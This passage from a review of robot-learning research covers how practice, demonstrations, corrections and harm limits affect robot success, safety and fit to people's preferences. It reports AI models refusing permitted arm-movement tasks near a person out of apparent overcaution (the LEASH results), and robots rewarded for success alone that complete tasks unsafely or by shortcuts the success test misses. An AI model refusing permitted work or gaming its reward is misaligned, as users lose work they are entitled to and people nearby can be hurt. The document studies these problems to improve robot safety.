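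The opposing view is that practice only refines what demonstrations teach. Dong and colleagues start practice only once a policy succeeds about 40% of the time, and train weaker policies on more demonstrations first. They do this because the policy is rewarded only when it succeeds. Twenty attempts at a 40% success rate give it about eight successes to learn from, but if it succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, there would be a 98% chance of no successes in twenty.

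Dong and colleagues also tested HIL-SERL, an earlier method that trains a new policy with human help instead of starting from a pretrained VLA. With the standard amount of practice, it never picked up a cube in 30 trials and made one pool shot. With more practice, it picked up the cube 27 times and made 13 pool shots, so extra practice can partly make up for the lack of a pretrained model.

Results from Jia and colleagues also suggest that π0.5 already had most of the necessary skill and that practice refined it. Training a single layer, about 1% of the model's trainable weights, worked as well as training all the layers. With corrections during training, successes on three real tasks (putting away scissors, inserting a screw and cutting open a box) rose from 48 to 90 out of 90. The single-layer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small helper networks also learned during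 practice, and a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

Practice can also narrow what a robot does. Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, found that a policy's attempts grew more alike as simulated practice went on, and its progress stalled. Training on the 512 most varied attempts out of 1,024 worked about as well as training on all of them. To counter the narrowing, they sort the demonstrations into six styles of behaviour and tell the policy which style to try, so even the variety in its practice comes from people.

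On a real robot, ordinary practice raised success at folding clothes from 75% to 90%. Unfamiliar lighting reduced that to 65%, a drop of 25 points, compared with 20 points before practice (from 75% to 55%). With the six styles, success was 95% in the original setting and 80% under the new lighting. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but it makes sense that practice under one set of conditions won't prepare a robot for others. If the mug always starts on the left during practice too, the robot can keep earning the reward by reaching to the left of the laptop.

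In these experiments, the robots mostly learned to do reliably what they could already do sometimes. The improvement from 68% to 100% seems too large to call "polish", because it turns a demo into a usable machine. But when a robot can't do something at all, a demonstration or a well-timed correction produces the first success much faster than practice does.

### What practice costs

Most of these systems need a lot of human time for every new task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that a person generally has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and perform the correction. Its method gives these jobs to a program that learns alongside the policy, with a human on hand as a safety backup. RECAP also needs people to label the attempts and reset the scene. A round of box assembly involved 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 robot-hours, not counting resets. Dong and colleagues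 needed far less robot time, but somebody still had to write a success test for each task and reset many of the scenes.

Every attempt also wears down the robot and the objects it handles, and exploring means trying actions that may turn out badly. *FORCE* (2026) lists unsafe behaviour from uncontrolled exploration among the risks of such training and recommends controlled settings. A factory can fence off a robot that is learning to use a utility knife, but it is harder to keep people out of a family kitchen while a robot practises handling hot coffee.

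The success label also determines what the robot gets better at. For scooping sweets, Dong and colleagues' program looks for sweet-coloured pixels in the scoop, then checks that enough of them disappear over the target container, but it doesn't check how the scoop got there. RECAP's raters judge several aspects of quality before an attempt counts as a success, and the collar test shows that a stricter label can change how the robot works. But among the attempts that pass, faster ones always score higher because each step is penalised by one point. If the label for the mug task only requires a full mug standing upright on the tray, a robot that swings it quickly past somebody's face scores higher than one that waits for them to move.

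## Does richer supervision make robots safer and more acceptable to people?

"Human-compatible" can mean any of four things, and a robot can manage one without the others. People want a robot to finish its job and to avoid hurting anyone or breaking anything. They expect it to follow ordinary social rules, such as not reaching across someone who is eating. Its owner may also want it to fit a personal habit, such as leaving the mug within reach of the left hand.

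A success rate shows only how often the robot finishes the job. The usual test checks where the objects are at the end, so it can miss harm and rudeness, which mostly happen while the robot is working. A robot also passes if it puts a mug where its owner doesn't want it, unless the test includes the owner's preference.

### Succeeding unsafely

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm such tests miss. It examined simulated attempts by 24 VLAs at standard LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks, without changing the tasks or the policies. An attempt counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. Each limit applied only where it made sense, so the robot could still tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

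Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO attempts, yet 18–28% of each one's attempts were unsafe. In RoboCasa's kitchens, 38–56% of each policy's successful attempts broke at least one limit. More successful policies weren't safer there either. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of its attempts and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 in 43.1%, but about half of each policy's attempts were safe.

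Most of the LIBERO policies had learned only by imitation, and 71.8–82.0% of their attempts were safe, depending on the policy. Two others had also practised, and their results fell within that range, at 76.4% and 78.2%. Two policies are too few to show whether practice makes robots safer, but practice that rewards only success does not encourage a robot to be gentle.

The label "unsafe" is strict: it covers pushing a salt shaker 6 mm, which hurts nobody. Some tasks may also be impossible to do within the safety limits, since every successful attempt by every policy to move an object from a drawer to a counter exceeded at least one. The simulated contact forces are imprecise, and the scenes contain no people. In a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

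Other tests add hazards to the scene. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes 66 simulated scenarios with risks such as excessive force, heat and getting in a partner's way. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports fundamental weaknesses even in policies trained on 19,700 collision-free demonstrations. Careful demonstrations of safe work may not show a robot how to get out of a dangerous situation.

### Recognizing danger

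A robot can cause harm because it doesn't recognize a danger, or because it recognizes the danger but moves badly. Google DeepMind's two ASIMOV benchmarks from 2025 test recognition through judgements about text, images and video. They don't test physical behaviour or compare imitation-only policies.

The earlier benchmark appears in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also describes how to generate written safety rules for robots. Automatically amending one set of rules raised its alignment score on the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

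*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on hospital injury reports. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action would help. Human raters supplied the correct answers. Three leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Models recognized risks less accurately in videos than in written scenarios, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

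Another 164 images came with a rule about the robot's own limits, such as a maximum weight. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle, and they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 such examples with written reasoning. Each example listed every object, checked each one against the rule, and pointed only to the permitted ones. Next, they had the model practise, and penalised it for pointing to a forbidden object. The resulting model broke the rules less often than any other model tested. This is good evidence that written reasoning and practice can improve a model's judgement, though pointing to a safe object is much easier than picking it up safely.

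The 2026 successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests behavior closer to what a working robot does. It checks whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It covers the planner's decisions, not the quality of the movements, and Parada reports no scores.

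A model that recognizes danger could also monitor a robot while it moves. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models could tell from images that a robot was touching a person or about to. It concludes that models can describe a scene fluently and still judge contact poorly. *SafeCasa* (2026) reports that training on labelled examples of unsafe moments helps, but that the trained models still struggled with recordings of robot policies attempting tasks.

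### Training with a limit on harm

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested physical behaviour, mostly in simulated homes. A robot had to find an object, pick one up, or both. The homes contained hazards such as tight corners, fragile objects close together, and a knife balanced on the edge of a table. The robot received a one-point penalty for each safety violation.

The training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J_r$ among those whose expected cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $b$. It does this by maximizing

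$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big)$$

while adjusting the weight $\lambda$, which can't be negative. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ grows and violations become more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and the task matters more. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that a policy reached after ordinary practice.

Their comparison includes an imitation-only policy. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

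| Training | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| With practice for success | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| With harm subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| With a limit on harm | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

On the longest task, practice for success alone made the robot over four times as successful but tripled the measured harm. Part of the increase may come from the robot getting further into the task, where there is more to bump into. When practice also included a limit on harm, total measured harm over the three tasks was 84% lower than with practice for success alone and 73% lower than with imitation alone. Success was slightly higher than with practice for success alone. It was about twice as high as with imitation alone for finding an object, and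 more than four times as high on the longest task.

The hazards in the training homes were essential. When robots trained with the same limit in single rooms without hazards, the cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Robots should also avoid causing damage when they can't complete a task, so Zhang and colleagues tested them on tasks that were practically impossible. The average cost was 2.2 with the limit, 14.6 with imitation alone and 71.7 with ordinary practice.

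Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this kind of training can still leave violations or make a robot too cautious. Their method estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm from its current state. Suppose an arm is moving towards someone at 1 metre per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 25 cm to stop, so if the person is 20 cm away, a collision is already unavoidable. The policy learns to pursue the task while it can still stay safe, and to concentrate on recovery when it nears danger.

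Across five benchmarks, this reduced the cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores for training, so nobody has to label each step, but Wang, Xu and Huang's results suggest that such scores may be wrong about contact. Practice can also be dangerous, so *SafeDojo* (2026) describes practising inside a learned video model that predicts progress and collisions from the robot's planned actions.

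Robots can also learn safety from comparisons between attempts. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of attempts by π0.5 and trained it to prefer the safe attempt in each pair. Both attempts started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe, so π0.5 couldn't have learned the difference from success labels. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The preferences came from the simulator's measurements rather than from people.

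These experiments show that a robot causes less harm when its training includes a measure of harm. None of them trains the same robot with reasons, instructions, comparisons and corrections in turn and measures the resulting harm, so they don't show which kind of supervision works best.

### People and traffic cones

Robots that share a pavement with people should usually give a person more room than they give a traffic cone. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether OmniVLA, a navigation model trained by behaviour cloning, does this. They used an image generator to replace each pedestrian in a set of photographs with an object in the same place, such as a cone or a bin.

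OmniVLA planned almost the same path in both cases. It made wider detours around whatever stood out more from the background, so a brightly dressed pedestrian could get more room than one in grey. Yet simple classifiers could use the network's internal features to tell people from objects and to predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. Behaviour cloning hadn't taught the policy to use this information.

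The researchers added two kinds of supervision. They trained the model to leave at least 15 cm more room for the person than for the object that replaced them. They also labelled each recorded moment by how close the robot came to an obstacle in the next second, and used these labels to teach the model to slow down or stop early. In 4,902 recorded situations that the model hadn't seen, planned paths passing within 60 cm of an obstacle fell from 2,460 to 334. The model's accuracy at treating people and objects differently rose from 53% to 93%.

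People got an average of only 4.5 cm more room than objects, a difference a pedestrian might not notice. In tests on a real four-legged robot, the robot got past a pedestrian to its goal in all five trials with the new policy, compared with one of five with the original. Wang and colleagues measured distances and collisions, but not whether pedestrians felt comfortable or whether the robot yielded when it should.

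### Fitting one person's habits

Personal habits, unlike social rules, differ from person to person, so a robot has to infer them or ask. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the robot does both. For example, a person steering a robot to throw away a can might take it straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction is the same each time, so it doesn't explain the detour. A language model, GPT-4, compares descriptions of the two scenes and suggests possible reasons, such as wanting to keep away from electronics. The policy then learns from images that mark only the objects relevant to the likeliest reason. On a real robot, a policy trained this way also avoided a laptop, although the demonstrations had included only a drill.

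GPT-4 also gives each reason a probability, and the robot asks the person when the probabilities are too evenly spread, meaning their entropy is above 1. The robot goes ahead if one reason has a probability of 80% and two others have 10% each, but it asks if four reasons are equally likely.

Twelve people aged 18 to 29 tried out the questions on a computer, without a robot. For six situations, such as having guests for dinner, they typed a preference in their own words and also edited a list of the features that the robot should consider. They rated both methods on seven-point scales. Typing a preference felt less mentally demanding, less rushed and less frustrating, and took less effort. The effect on frustration was very large, with an average difference between the methods of about 2.4 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants, compared with 0.7 times for mental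 demand. The participants' ratings of how well they had done didn't differ significantly between the methods.

Peng and colleagues say this result isn't surprising, since writing a sentence is easier than checking a list. The answers were also useful in simulation, where policies trained with them did better than policies that relied on GPT-4's best guess, and better than plain behaviour cloning. But the participants were twelve young adults at a computer, so the study can't show what it is like to live with a robot that asks such questions. Yang and colleagues tested language feedback on a real robot arm, but with only ten people and one short task.

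*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no input from the person after the demonstration. The method starts with a simple reward, such as one for getting close to the goal, and works out the best path under that reward. GPT-4o compares this path with the person's, names a feature missing from the reward, and writes code to measure it. The method then refits the reward and repeats the cycle until the reward explains the demonstration.

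In one simulation, an arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The researchers moved the goal and scored the new path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When the preference was to keep the mug away from the laptop, the method scored 0.90. A reward learned directly from all the positions scored 0.40, hardly better than random (0.37). When the preference was to keep the mug away from the person, the method scored only 0.66, about the same as a simpler method that prompted the language model. Most people share these preferences, and a language model has much less information to work from when an owner wants something unusual.

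### When the aims conflict

Training for one aim can undo progress on another. When Wang and colleagues trained OmniVLA only to distinguish people from objects, its accuracy reached 96%, but near-collisions rose slightly, to 2,580. Training it only to avoid collisions cut near-collisions to 1,043, but accuracy fell to 36%, below its starting level. The final model did well on both only after the researchers gave information about people a separate path through the network and protected what the model had already learned.

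Caution can also make a robot useless, since a robot that won't move near people can't hand them anything. *LEASH* (2026) describes tests in which general AI models planned a robot arm's movements. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely refused the tasks that involved a person. On the real arm, every model except Grok 4.7 refused both such tasks without moving. When asked why, the models cited camera accuracy and calibration, but the researchers suspect that built-in safety rules made the models too cautious.

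Speed causes a similar conflict. If a robot is limited to 30% of its normal speed when somebody is within a metre, carrying the mug past a seated person takes 33 seconds instead of 10. RECAP's scoring subtracts a point for every step, so it would rate the slower trip much worse. The seated person might prefer it, or might find a slow arm hovering nearby more unsettling than a quick one. The benchmarks here measure forces, distances and violations, which don't show how the movement feels to that person.

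The robot's behavior may also bother someone other than the person who teaches it. An owner who wants coffee quickly might demonstrate the shortest route, even if it passes close to a visitor's chair. Peng and colleagues' methods would learn the owner's preference, since the visitor gave no demonstrations and answered no questions. Asking everyone in the room would be fairer but more annoying. With a lower entropy threshold, the robot would make fewer wrong guesses but interrupt people more often, and the twelve-participant study doesn't show what balance people would prefer.

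### Limits outside the policy

A visitor's safety shouldn't depend on how well the owner taught the robot. Engineers can limit speed, force and reach in the robot's controller, so the limits hold regardless of what the policy outputs. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes protective measures from an international standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, including slowing down when a person comes near, stopping below a minimum distance, and keeping the robot inside a fixed space. One example rule limits the robot to 30% speed within a metre of a person. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, an arm moving at 30% speed has 9% of its full-speed kinetic energy.

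*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* puts rules in a language model's prompt to test whether the model follows them. A speed limit in the prompt can influence the model, but it can't prevent a fast movement the way the same limit in the motor controller can.

Training with a limit on harm may prevent more kinds of harm, but it offers less certainty. SafeVLA's limit applies to the average cost, so a limit of 2 would allow nine attempts without a violation and a tenth with a cost of 20. The training also can't guarantee that the average stays the same in a new home. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in their simulated homes, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 3.1, even though the robot had no broken parts and the request was ordinary. The new cost was still far below the 12.4 of the policy with ordinary practice, so the training helped.

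*VLSA* (2025) similarly criticizes training that treats safety as a penalty, and instead adds a layer that constrains a VLA's actions while it runs. Extra checks needn't slow a robot down much. The three checks that *LEASH* adds to a planning model accounted for 0.66% of the cost of a run and increased the average time by 3.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

An outside limit can guarantee only what it measures and controls. A fixed cap on speed needs little more than a working controller, but slowing down near people also requires a sensor that detects them. If a camera misses a child behind a chair, the robot keeps its normal speed. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models can detect people and stop the robot, but calls this feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

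Limits on speed and force also don't prevent every injury. A robot can scald somebody without touching them by slowly tilting a mug over their lap. A limit on tilt would help, but the robot would have to suspend it when somebody asks it to pour, and it would need to know whether the mug was full. No safety standard can specify which side of the desk the owner wants the mug on, so the robot has to learn that from the owner.
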